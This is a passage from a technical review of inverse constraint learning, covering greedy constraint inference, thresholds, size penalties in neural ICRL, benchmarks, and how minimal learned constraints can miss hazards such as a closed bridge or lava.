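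### The case for accepting over-restriction

Where stopping is harmless, over-restriction has advantages, partly because it is usually easy to see. An owner notices when a robot refuses to fetch a cup, but may not find out that the robot wrongly treats a shelf as able to bear its weight until the shelf breaks. Some mistaken bans also go unnoticed until the task changes.

The rule is also easy to relax. If the learner defines its safe set by a list, a fixed distance or a convex hull, another demonstration can add to that set but never remove anything from it. If every demonstration is safe, adding more can only reduce the learner's false bans. But an unsafe demonstration makes the learner permit something dangerous until somebody removes the recording.

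A filter that leaves more runs unfinished can still be worth using. When Seo and colleagues applied theirs to a policy that imitated 200 safe recordings of the block task, failures fell from 44% of runs to 15%, unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%, and successes rose slightly, from 52% to 57%. If a person can step in and finish the job, most owners would happily accept more unfinished runs in exchange for fewer failures, and the case for the filter is stronger still where a failure would injure someone.

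However, that filter had also learned from labelled failures. A version that learned only from successful runs, which is closer to the demonstrated-only rule, made the robot less useful and only a little safer. The robot succeeded in 50% of runs, failed in 38% and left 12% unfinished.

Relaxing the rule also requires someone to supply data. An agent that obeys the rule perfectly never enters an undemonstrated state, so it cannot discover on its own that the farm road is open. A person has to drive on it first, and the drivers who provided the recordings had no reason to do so.

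## Adding constraints one at a time until avoidance is explained

The smallest-constraint rule permits everything at first and adds a ban only where the demonstrators' behaviour would otherwise be hard to explain. Scobee and Sastry do this with a *greedy* algorithm, which adds the best available constraint at each step and never revises an earlier choice. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this procedure.

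### From candidates to a constraint

The learner begins with a list of simple candidates, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. Forbidding an action rules it out everywhere, as a ban on left turns would. Forbidding a feature rules out every step that has it, such as every step on wet ground. A grid with 81 cells, eight moves and two kinds of coloured ground gives 91 candidates. There are 2⁹¹ ways to combine them, far too many to score, so the algorithm scores only single candidates and repeats four steps:

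1. Predict how an agent would behave if it obeyed only the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate, work out what share of the predicted trajectories it would rule out.
3. Discard any candidate that would rule out a demonstration, and pick the one with the largest share from the rest.
4. If this candidate improves the fit by more than a threshold, add it and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

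To make these predictions with the maximum-entropy model, the learner works backwards from the end of the task to find how likely each move is in each state, then forwards from the start to find where those moves lead. Ziebart and colleagues' original method counted visits to each state, but Scobee and Sastry count trajectories, because banning a roundabout would rule out only one trip by a driver who circled it three times.

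Step 3 rules out any constraint that even one demonstration violates. If one walker in a hundred cuts across the corner of a flower bed, the algorithm can never forbid that corner. The recordings must therefore be free of violations, a requirement that Scobee and Sastry hope to relax in later work.

The threshold in step 4 applies to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the predicted trajectories are from the recorded ones:

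D = Σ P_D(ξ) ln( P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ) )

P_D(ξ) is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ, and P_C(ξ) is the probability the model gives it under constraint C. If a new ban rules out a share p of the predicted trajectories, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable, so the divergence falls by −ln(1 − p). This drop is the gain per demonstration in the commuter's table, so any threshold on it sets the minimum share a ban must rule out to be added. The table below applies four thresholds to the commuter, who always takes B because closed bridges block A and D, although C is open.

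| Threshold | Share of predicted trips a ban must exceed | Routes the algorithm bans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | None |
| 0.5 | 39% | A |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | A and C |
| 0.01 | 1% | A, C and D |

As with the cut-offs discussed earlier, no threshold bans exactly A and D. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* reports that earlier work suggests thresholds from 0.01 to 2, but for this commuter, thresholds in that range produce anywhere from no bans to all three.

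The learner has to recalculate the shares in every round because each ban raises the predicted shares of the remaining routes. At first, the model predicts C on only 9% of trips, which is below the threshold of 0.1. After the learner bans A, C's share rises to 27%.

Scobee and Sastry chose KL divergence so that the stopping point would not depend on the number of demonstrations. The formula −ln(1 − p) does not use the demonstrations, which affect the result only by ruling out constraints they violate. More demonstrations can therefore remove false bans, but they never help the algorithm find a constraint it has missed. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm bans C after a single trip on B, although a driver who was free to use C would skip it on 73% of trips. With the same threshold, it still permits D after a thousand trips on B, although under the model, if D were open, the chance of never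 seeing it in those trips would be below one in 500,000.

### How close greedy comes to the best choice

Step 3 is a version of the *maximum coverage problem*, a standard problem in computer science. Given a collection of overlapping sets, the task is to pick a fixed number of them that together cover as much as possible. Here each candidate is a set containing the trajectories it would rule out, and each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. The greedy approach of always picking the set that covers the most new ground is fast, and it has a known guarantee. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i picks, the algorithm has ruled out at least

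1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best i candidates could have ruled out. That is 75% for two picks and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a modest gap in coverage can produce a large gap in fit. If the best pair of bans would rule out 96% of the predicted trajectories, it would make each demonstration 25 times as probable. A pair chosen one ban at a time is only guaranteed to rule out 72%, which would make each demonstration about 3.6 times as probable.

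It also says nothing about whether the bans are correct. Suppose a town has three bridges, X, Y and Z, and a ring road that crosses none of them. Y and Z are closed, X is sound, and every recorded trip uses the ring road. With no bans, the model predicts these trips:

| Route | Share of predicted trips |
|---|---|
| X, then Y | 22% |
| X, then Z | 22% |
| Y only | 20% |
| Z only | 20% |
| Ring road | 16% |

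Banning Y and Z, the two closed bridges, would explain the recordings perfectly. But the algorithm first bans X, the sound bridge, because X appears on 44% of the predicted trips and the others on 42% each. With a threshold of 0.1, it then bans Y and Z as well and never lifts the ban on X, even though that ban no longer helps explain the recordings. With a threshold of 0.5, the result is worse. Banning X gains 0.58, but the next ban would gain only 0.44, so the algorithm stops with X banned and both closed bridges permitted.

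A final check that tested whether each ban could be lifted would remove the ban on X in the first case, but not in the second, where X is the only ban and still appears to explain a great deal.

### Tests on a grid, people and pendulums

In Scobee and Sastry's main simulation, an agent travels from the bottom left corner of a nine-by-nine grid to the bottom right. It can move in eight directions and loses reward for the distance it travels. Some cells have green or blue features. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then forbidden states.

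The method missed one true constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would hardly ever make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. The omission does no harm as long as the goal stays on the right.

Scobee and Sastry compared several thresholds, averaging results over ten sets of demonstrations for each, and chose 0.1. Lower thresholds produced a larger share of false bans. At 0.1, false bans were rare given enough demonstrations, and the method still predicted the agent's behaviour well.

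*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* compared thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2 on a five-by-five grid, and the highest threshold gave the fewest false bans. That alone is a poor reason to choose it, because a learner that bans nothing also makes no false bans. The number of true constraints the learner misses matters just as much.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor, which they divided into cells one foot square. They learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, rather than assuming one. This is a sensible approach when we don't know what people want, at least where their behaviour was recorded before the constraint appeared.

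The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor but banned only some of its cells. After those bans, few predicted paths reached the remaining cells, so banning them would have gained too little to meet the threshold. The algorithm also banned three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, but it probably would also have caused more false bans elsewhere.

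The result also depends on the size of the cells. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* notes that where many routes lead around any one state, banning it changes the fit very little. Suppose a wall is ten cells wide, and 8% of the predicted trajectories cross each cell, with none crossing two. The wall blocks 80% of the trajectories, but no single cell blocks the 9.5% that a threshold of 0.1 requires, so the algorithm bans none of them. If the cells were twice as wide, each would block 16% and the algorithm would start banning them.

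A learner can also skip the threshold and rank the candidates. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* does this for a simulated pendulum, dividing its angles and speeds into 100 regions and forbidding one. After nine demonstrations, the forbidden region was typically among the five most likely candidates. In a harder test, the pendulum could also change length, making it a rough model of a person standing up from a chair. After five demonstrations, the top two candidates matched the forbidden region well. The method is intended to find which joint positions people with back pain avoid, and a short ranked list may be enough for a clinician to decide what to examine first.

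When actions have uncertain results, the share of trajectories no longer works as a score, because a trajectory may be rare through bad luck instead of choice. McPherson and colleagues replace it with a ratio that measures how much a candidate would shrink the agent's options, weighted by their expected reward. They calculate the ratio backwards from the end of the task and choose the candidate with the lowest ratio at the start. A single backward pass scores every candidate, and the amount of computation grows at the same rate as in Scobee and Sastry's version.

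Choosing when to stop adding constraints is no easier when outcomes depend partly on chance. In McPherson and colleagues' slippery grid, someone who stopped when the gains dropped off would have missed a real constraint.

### Which constraint counts as smallest

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes the field's goal as recovering the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert's data. Finding the minimum set conflicts with finding the best explanation, because the constraint that fits best is usually the largest. "Minimum" is also ambiguous. Suppose a driver passes up two quicker routes to work. Any of the four bans below would explain why.

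| Ban | Places banned | Area | Average delay on other trips | Predicted trips ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market square, which both routes cross | 1 | 6,000 m² | 5 min | 70% |
| Two short bridges, one on each route | 2 | 300 m² | 8 min | 70% |
| Two quiet lanes, one on each route | 2 | 2,000 m² | 1 min | 70% |
| The old town, including the square | 5 | 20,000 m² | 12 min | 85% |

Banning the square forbids the fewest places, banning the bridges forbids the least area, and banning the lanes loses the least reward. Banning the old town is the most informative because it also explains why the driver never takes certain slower routes.

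Scobee and Sastry define size as the number of single states, actions or features in the constraint. Their algorithm doesn't minimise this number directly, but it would start by banning the square, because banning a single bridge or lane would block only one of the two routes. A learner that minimised area would ban the bridges and leave the square open. The recordings fit both constraints, so whether a delivery van may cross the square depends only on how size is measured.

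The demonstrations don't contain enough information to measure lost reward. On the commute, all four bans reduce the driver's reward by the same amount, because each leaves the recorded route as the best one available. The reductions differ only on other trips, so the learner would need to know which trips are likely.

Choosing the constraint with the fewest shapes, rather than the fewest forbidden places, gives a different answer. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) describe the forbidden region as a union of boxes. They add boxes one at a time until some arrangement avoids every demonstrated state and touches every trajectory that would have been better than a demonstration. Using boxes lets the method handle robot arms with seven joints, where a grid would need far too many cells.

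However, using the fewest boxes may forbid more ground than necessary. Suppose better paths prove that a corridor is unsafe at 2 metres and at 8 metres from its entrance, and nobody has walked between those points. A single box can cover both points only by also covering the 6 metres between them. If there are two separate hazards, a learner limited to one box will treat the safe stretch between them as definitely forbidden.

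The opposite error, allowing too few boxes, is more dangerous. If demonstrations closely surround one hazard, a learner limited to one box will conclude that everywhere else is safe, even if a second hazard exists that no demonstrator had reason to go near. Chou and colleagues point out that demonstrations alone can never show how many boxes are enough, because part of the constraint may not have affected any demonstration. If the user can supply an upper limit on the number of boxes, the learner's certain conclusions become reliable again, but there may be few of them.

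The set of cells that every possible explanation forbids is smaller still. In their earlier work, Chou and colleagues find this set by marking one cell at a time as safe and checking whether any explanation still fits. On the five-by-five grid, it consists of the six cells known to be forbidden. The set isn't itself an explanation, because it allows a shorter path through the two doubtful cells.

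### Comparing the demonstrator with random behaviour

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a different notion of informativeness. Its method learns *specifications*, which are yes-or-no rules about a whole trajectory, such as "after getting wet, dry off before recharging". A list of forbidden places cannot express this rule, because the same charging point is allowed when the robot is dry but forbidden when it is wet.

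They score a rule by comparing how often the demonstrations obey it with how often random actions would. If a fraction p of N demonstrations obey the rule, and random actions obey it with probability q, the score is

N × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

provided that p is at least q. Rules that the demonstrator obeys less often than chance are excluded.

When every demonstration obeys the rule, the part in brackets is −ln q. A rule that random actions always obey, such as "stay on the map" when there is no way off it, scores 0. A rule that random actions obey half the time scores 0.69 per demonstration, and one that they obey 1% of the time scores 4.6. The score is higher for rules that are harder to follow by accident because the demonstrator is more likely to have been following them on purpose.

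Under this score, a single violation doesn't disqualify a rule. If four out of five demonstrations obey a rule that random actions would obey 10% of the time, the rule scores 1.36 per demonstration. That is higher than the score for a rule that all five obey but random actions would obey half the time. The method therefore tolerates human error better than Scobee and Sastry's.

It shares maximum likelihood's bias towards strict rules, though. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if the same demonstrations obey several nested rules, each permitting everything the stricter ones permit, the strictest scores highest. They call it the smallest specification because it permits the fewest trajectories, but it is the largest constraint in the sense used so far. If the candidates included the rule "do exactly what one of the recordings shows", that rule would score highest.

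The method therefore depends heavily on its list of candidate rules. In one test, a robot on a grid already knew that it had to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations to convey that it must also dry off before charging if it had stepped in water. A simple grammar for combining tile colours and past events produced 930 candidate rules, and the method picked the right one.

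The nesting result also made the search faster. The program started with the strictest rules and skipped any rule that fit no more demonstrations than a stricter one it had already considered. So it calculated the success rate of random actions for only 172 rules, and the search took about 95 seconds.

Random behaviour is a crude standard of comparison when the learner knows what the demonstrator wants. A commuter who picked among the four routes at random would use each on a quarter of trips. Bans on A, C and D would then all score 0.29 per trip, even though only A would have saved time. Comparing the demonstrations with random moves would also reveal the diagonal ban that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed, since about one random move in eight would use that diagonal. But the comparison would give equally strong support for banning a legal diagonal that the agent never needed.

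## Penalising the size of a constraint learned by a neural network

Scobee and Sastry choose bans from a list, but a walking robot's state may consist of a hundred continuous numbers, which have too many combinations to list. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a neural network that scores any step the robot might take, and adds a penalty on the size of the learned constraint. The penalty serves the same purpose as the threshold in the greedy algorithm.

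### How the network learns what is permitted

As described earlier, the network gives each step a score ζ from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted), and the product of the scores along a trajectory τ, written ζ(τ), replaces the yes-or-no test in the maximum-entropy model. The average log-likelihood is then

L = (1/N) Σ [β R(τᵢ) + ln ζ(τᵢ)] − ln ∫ exp(β R(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ

The sum covers the N demonstrations, and β measures how close the demonstrator comes to perfect optimisation. The integral covers every possible trajectory and plays the part of Z(C). Nobody can compute it for a robot, but training needs only the direction in which to adjust the network:

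∇L = (average of ∇ ln ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ ln ζ(τ) over the learner's trajectories)

The first term raises the scores of steps the demonstrators take, and the second lowers the scores of steps the learner takes. If both take a step equally often, the two terms cancel. If only the learner takes a step, its score keeps falling.

Training repeats three stages:

1. Train the learner's policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average of 1 − ζ(τ) close to zero.
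2. Record a batch of the policy's trajectories.
3. Adjust the network to raise L, then return to the first stage.

The first stage is slow, so Anwar and colleagues adjust the network up to ten times on each batch. They correct for the outdated policy by weighting each step by its new score divided by its old one. If a step's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the step counts half as much, because an up-to-date learner would take it less often. The correction becomes less reliable as the scores drift, so they stop adjusting once the drift passes a limit.

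The derivation assumes a learner that behaves as randomly as the maximum-entropy model, which requires an entropy bonus during policy training, but Anwar and colleagues list a bonus of zero for every experiment. In the game described earlier, a learner without the bonus took only route A and then settled on B, so nothing pushed the constraint player to forbid C or D. Some of the restraint in their results may therefore come from the missing bonus instead of the penalty.

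### A fixed price for each ban

To stop the network from forbidding too much, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty from the likelihood:

δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

The sum covers the demonstrations and the learner's current batch. A trajectory adds nothing if all its steps score 1, and it adds δ if any step scores 0. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1 and was set to 0.5 or 0.6.

In small problems, the same idea becomes a fixed penalty for each ban, which is how Liu and colleagues write it in their survey. The learner adds a ban only if it raises the total log-likelihood by more than the penalty. As with the thresholds, no value of the penalty yields the commuter's true constraint, which forbids A and D.

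The gain from each ban grows with every recorded trip, but the penalty for it stays the same. The table shows this as the commuter keeps taking B and the learner considers banning A, then C, then D.

| Trips, all on B | Gain from A | Gain from C | Gain from D | Banned at price 1 | Banned at price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.31 | 0.02 | A | None |
| 4 | 4.34 | 1.23 | 0.07 | A, C | A |
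| 7 | 7.60 | 2.16 | 0.13 | A, C | A, C |
| 60 | 65.1 | 18.5 | 1.09 | A, C, D | A, C |
| 120 | 130 | 37.0 | 2.18 | A, C, D | A, C, D |

As the number of trips grows, the gains in likelihood eventually exceed any fixed penalty, and the learner ends up with the demonstrated-only rule. Dividing the likelihood by the number of trips prevents this. The gains then stay at 1.09, 0.31 and 0.02, so with a penalty of 0.5 the learner bans only A, whether the record holds four trips or four thousand.

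The right choice depends on how independent the recordings are, which the designer has to judge. A hundred trips without C are strong evidence against it if the commuter chose afresh each morning, but they add little to the first few if the commuter settled on B years ago.

### What the penalty reaches

Anwar and colleagues average the likelihood, but their formula sums the penalty, so the penalty's relative strength depends on the batch size. If the penalty were averaged too, then for a trajectory that only the learner takes, the likelihood would push ln ζ(τ) down with a strength of 1 and the penalty would push it up with a strength of δζ(τ). The downward push would always be stronger, because δ and ζ(τ) are both below 1.

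With δ at 0.5, the penalty cancels 40% of the downward push when the trajectory scores 0.8, but only 5% when it scores 0.1. The penalty therefore slows a ban at first and fades as the ban takes hold. At δ = 0, nothing slows the ban. With δ close to 1, the penalty almost cancels the downward push for a trajectory that scores near 1, so a network that starts by permitting everything would take a very long time to forbid even route A.

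If the penalty is a sum, as printed, a batch of 20 learner trajectories makes it 20 times as strong. With δ at 0.5, it then outweighs the likelihood for any trajectory that scores above 0.1. A network that starts by permitting the closed bridge on A would keep permitting it, and the learner would keep using it. Anyone who copies δ from another experiment therefore needs to know how that experiment scaled the two terms.

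The length of a trajectory also matters. Anwar and colleagues' simulated two-legged runner takes 1,000 steps per trial. If every step scores 0.99, the product of the scores is about 0.00004, and a penalty on the whole trajectory has almost no effect. Penalising each step separately would avoid this.

The penalty helps most clearly on trajectories that both the demonstrators and the learner take. Suppose the demonstrators take a route on 30% of trips, the learner takes it on 40%, and the route's score is 0.8. The likelihood pushes the score down with a strength of 0.1, even though the route is known to be safe. An averaged penalty with δ at 0.5 pushes it up with a strength of 0.28, so the route stays permitted.

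The penalty has no effect on states that neither the demonstrators nor the learner visits, because they don't appear in the sum. The network still scores them, and those scores depend on how it generalises. Suppose the commuter's learner has tried A and B but never C or D. Even with the same demonstrations and δ, whether the network forbids C and D can depend on its input. If its only input is whether a route crosses a bridge, it learns from A and B that bridges are forbidden, so it forbids D and permits C, which happens to be correct. If its only input is travel time, it may learn that 10 minutes is forbidden and 20 is permitted, and it will probably permit both C and D because they are slower, even though D's bridge is closed. If its input is distance from the recorded road, it may forbid both.

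A penalty computed over every possible state would actually favour constraints that permit more. This is easy to compute on a grid, but for a robot the designer would have to sample from the whole state space, and most random settings of a hundred joint angles and speeds describe states the robot could never reach.

### Moving a learned constraint to another robot

Anwar and colleagues first checked whether their method could reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour. One task used a small track where the agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a marked tile. The demonstrator drives around the track as intended, but an agent that maximises only reward moves back and forth over a single tile. The other tasks used the two-legged runner and a four-legged robot called Ant. Both can move backwards more easily than forwards, but must not go more than 3 units behind the origin.

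Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first trains an ordinary classifier to tell the demonstrators' trajectories from those of an agent that ignores the constraint. The second, based on an imitation method called GAIL, adds ln ζ to the reward, so a step whose score ζ is near zero carries a huge penalty. The GAIL variant did as well as their method on all the original tasks, and both reached the demonstrators' level, but the classifier did much worse.

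The difference appeared when they moved the constraints learned from Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple Point robot, which earns reward by moving anticlockwise around a circle with a radius of 10 units. Only the constraints learned by Anwar and colleagues' method let the new robots reach expert-level reward. With the constraints from the other two methods, the robots never broke the true rule. But they earned less than a robot that ignored the rule, even though that robot lost most of its possible reward because each trial ended as soon as it broke the rule.

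Anwar and colleagues conclude that the two simpler methods forbid too much. The GAIL variant's success on the original task had hidden this, probably because Ant could do well without entering most of the safe area, while Point had to cross it.

The test is good evidence that one learned constraint was more useful than two others, but weak evidence that the penalty made the difference. Anwar and colleagues removed the correction for outdated policies and the early stopping, and found that both mattered, but they did not test removing the penalty. The constraint was also easy to learn. Its boundary is a straight line, and for the transfer to Point they retrained the network on Ant's position alone, so it could not learn to forbid a posture or a leg movement instead of the hazard.

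### A benchmark with known constraints

Liu and colleagues set the true constraints in their benchmark themselves, so they could compare them with the learned ones. On four seven-by-seven grids, most methods produced behaviour that closely matched the demonstrator's, but the learned constraints were very different from the true ones and usually larger. Two of the methods, including Anwar and colleagues', penalise the size of the constraint, but Liu and colleagues note that the penalty had limited effect.

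A learner can still find a small constraint. Yue and colleagues define the task so that non-critical actions carry no cost, and in a different set of grids they recovered only a fraction of the true constraint in two of four cases. Unlike a weak penalty, such a definition doesn't have to be weighed against the likelihood.

The benchmark also includes five simulated robots and a motorway simulator built from recordings of German traffic. In most robot tasks, the constraint limits how far the robot may go in one direction. The motorway tasks require the car to stay below 40 m/s or to keep at least 20 metres from other cars. The table gives each method's average reward before its first violation, then the share of test runs with a violation.

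| Task | GAIL variant | Anwar and colleagues | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 3,478 / 0% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% |
| Ant | 7,214 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% |
| Pendulum | 0.85 / 100% | 1.02 / 73% | 6.64 / 39% |
| Walker | 28 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
| Swimmer | 578 / 42% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |
| Motorway, speed | −19 / 14% | 1.0 / 31% | −0.9 / 24% |
| Motorway, distance | −17 / 19% | 2.2 / 41% | 4.6 / 31% |

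The variational method, which Liu and colleagues introduced, has the best overall balance, but no method is best everywhere. The violation rates also show that a learner can forbid too much in one place and too little in another. A general preference for smaller constraints cannot place a boundary as precisely as the pendulum task requires. In that task, the agent earns the full reward only when the cart is at least 0.01 units left of centre, and it breaks the rule at 0.015. A constraint that is 0.005 units too large removes the reward, while one that is slightly too small leads to a violation.

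Forbidding too much can cause other kinds of harm. When Liu and colleagues raised the required gap to 60 metres, a car given the true constraint often left the road to keep that distance. This is partly why they chose 20 metres for the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues also tested demonstrations that contained violations. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm never forbids anything that appears in even one demonstration, but a network can still give such behaviour a low score if the learner does it much more often than the demonstrators. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust of those tested, although its performance fell significantly when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations.

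In another test, a little random noise in the robots' movements made some learned constraints stricter and reduced violations. This fits the argument about the entropy bonus, that a learner that strays into more states gives the network more undemonstrated steps to forbid.

### Sparsity, uncertainty and entropy

The survey by Liu and colleagues recommends standard penalties that encourage *sparsity*, meaning that most states should carry no cost. The usual choice is the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the costs. A squared penalty adds up their squares instead, so it penalises small costs very little.

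The ℓ1 and squared penalties lead to different costs in the game between the policy player and the constraint player. In the first round, a learner with an entropy bonus takes A on 66% of trips, C on 9% and D on 0.4%, while the demonstrator takes only B. The constraint player gives each route a cost between 0 and 1, and the designer sets the penalty's weight to 0.1. Under an ℓ1 penalty, the constraint player benefits from putting a cost on a route only if the learner takes that route on more than 10% of trips, so A gets a cost of 1 and C and D get exactly 0. Under a squared penalty, A still gets 1, but C gets 0.45 and D gets 0.02.

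An ℓ1 penalty therefore draws a clear line between permitted and forbidden, but it does not determine where that line should be. Once A is ruled out, the learner takes C on 27% of trips, and the same penalty no longer keeps C from being forbidden.

The variational method also tracks uncertainty. For each step, its network returns two numbers that define a *Beta distribution* over possible scores from 0 to 1. A distribution with parameters 9 and 1 has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so the step is quite clearly permitted. With parameters 0.9 and 0.1, the average is still 0.9, but the standard deviation is 0.21. The agent draws several scores for each step and must satisfy all of them, which makes it more careful where the distribution is wide.

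Training balances the fit to the demonstrations against the distance between each distribution and a *prior*, the distribution that the designer assumes in advance. A prior with an average near 1 favours permission. In a textbook Bayesian calculation, the prior counts once, so it matters less as data accumulate. Liu and colleagues approximate this calculation but add the distance for every recorded step. Both terms therefore grow together, and a hundred identical trips outweigh the prior no more than one does. This sum also leaves out unvisited states, and the network may not assign them high uncertainty.

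The survey also lists maximum entropy as an indirect way to regularise a constraint. Maximum entropy does help select one constraint from the many that fit, but it doesn't favour a small one. The model gives every permitted trajectory some probability, so each extra ban improves the fit.

*Causal entropy* corrects a different error, which is treating chance as the agent's choice. It measures the randomness of the agent's choices, given what the agent has seen so far, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. Suppose a commuter's ferry leaves early one day in ten, which saves 50 minutes, or 5 points of reward. A model that weights whole trajectories by their reward would predict an early ferry on about 94% of trips. Four recordings of ordinary ferries would then look like evidence that the early one is forbidden. A causal model predicts the early ferry on 10% of trips, so it avoids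 this false ban. McPherson and colleagues use such a model for grids, and the survey lists a 2023 method by Baert and colleagues that extends it to continuous states. Both methods remove this kind of false ban, but they don't make the learner any more likely to permit route C.

### Penalising only the demonstrated steps

Neural ICRL has to learn a cost function, a policy, and a multiplier λ that sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward, all at the same time. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that λ is redundant if the network can produce costs on any scale, because doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every cost. They prove that, for such cost functions, the problem is equivalent to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the cost subtracted from the reward, so the learner can use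 that instead.

Their penalty is the average squared cost of the demonstrators' own steps. Unlike Anwar and colleagues, they do not penalise costs on the learner's trajectories, so costs can grow without limit wherever the demonstrators did not go. The penalty only keeps the network from forbidding things that are known to be safe, and does not favour a small constraint.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the method on the five robot tasks from the benchmark, with five training runs for each. Even their basic version had fewer violations than Liu and colleagues' implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. The full version also earned significantly more reward. Of the changes they tried, the penalty on demonstrated steps brought the largest gain. Violations rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

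That result fits the earlier calculation, in which the penalty helped mostly on routes that the demonstrators also took. The comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, though. The penalty replaced a cruder method that clipped the network's output to a fixed range, so part of the gain may come from dropping the clipping. Hugessen and colleagues also used a different algorithm to train the policy, and their results varied a lot between runs. These experiments also tested each robot on the task it had learned from, where forbidding an unneeded state does no harm.

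Researchers disagree about whether the simpler method produces constraints that work elsewhere. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning a correction to the reward takes less data than learning a constraint. They also find that the correction may fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment, for the same reason that a fixed penalty failed when the detour became longer. Hugessen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a designer can impose the learned cost as a constraint in the new task and find a new multiplier there, instead of transferring the result as a penalty.

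This works well if the cost is exactly zero wherever the agent is allowed to go, because a limit of zero then means the same thing on any scale. But a neural network usually assigns at least a small cost almost everywhere, so the designer needs a limit above zero. The right limit depends on the scale of the cost, which the method does not fix.

### Replacing the size penalty with distance

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, object to treating every step the learner takes as potentially forbidden. Many of these steps are safe, and where they overlap with the demonstrations, the network receives conflicting training signals and may forbid steps that the demonstrators took. Peng and Billard also note that earlier neural methods had mostly been used to learn straight boundaries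 in a single variable, and found that these methods did relatively poorly on curved boundaries.

The method treats the demonstrated states as permitted and the learner's states as unlabelled. It first keeps only the learner trajectories that earn clearly more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point. Within those trajectories, it uses as examples of forbidden states only those whose average distance to the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a cut-off. A network then learns to separate these examples from the demonstrated states.

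For the commuter, the first step removes C and D, because neither is faster than B. The second step protects the streets that A shares with B and marks only the parts of A well away from those streets. The method thus combines two kinds of evidence that the earlier rules used separately: whether a route would have earned more reward, and how far it lies from anything demonstrated.

The cut-off explicitly controls the size of the constraint. Peng and Billard note that a cut-off of zero forbids nearly every state the demonstrators did not visit, while a higher value gives a smaller constraint. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the right value is roughly the distance the demonstrators kept from the obstacle, which a person can estimate by looking. They admit that the choice is much harder when a state mixes quantities such as angles and speeds. In those cases, they rescale each quantity and forbid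 a fixed percentage of the most distant states, so the user has to guess how much of the learner's behaviour is unsafe.

Their method recovered curved constraints more accurately than the rival methods in four test environments and produced safer policies. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method generates its own better trajectories, and likewise relies on new evidence about undemonstrated states instead of a stronger size penalty.

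## How the smallest constraint leads to confident violations

In the commuter example, a learner that penalizes larger constraints strongly enough bans route A but permits D, even though D's bridge is closed. The mistake doesn't affect the commute, because D takes an hour and the agent has no more reason to use it than the driver had.

Now suppose the agent can also earn 5.5 points by dropping off a parcel along D. D's reward rises from −6 to −0.5, while B still earns −2 and C earns −3, so the agent takes D and drives onto the closed bridge.

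The learner's model contains no measure of doubt. The learned constraint is a list of bans that includes neither B, which the driver used every day, nor D, which the driver never used. When the learner started from a 50% chance that each route was closed, Bayes' rule put the chance that D was closed at 52% after four trips on B. A learner that keeps only the list discards that figure, so it treats D, a bridge that is more likely closed than open, the same as B.

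The risk also builds up over time. If 10% of unneeded routes are closed and each new task sends the agent down a different one, it has a 65% chance of meeting a closed route within ten tasks. More recordings of the old commute barely reduce this risk, because they contain almost no evidence about hazards on routes the driver had no reason to take. Similarly, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the diagonal ban, an error that is harmless only until someone moves the goal to the upper left.

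Testing the agent on its original task would not reveal such a gap, so *ILCL* moves each learned constraint to new, randomly generated environments and trains a new policy in each. An episode counts as a violation if even one step breaks the true constraint.

### Lava that was missing from training

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example of a hazard absent from training. It starts from a designer's written reward instead of demonstrations, but either can leave out a hazard. In the example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass where possible. She never thinks of lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

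Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the places she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it would lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × G)

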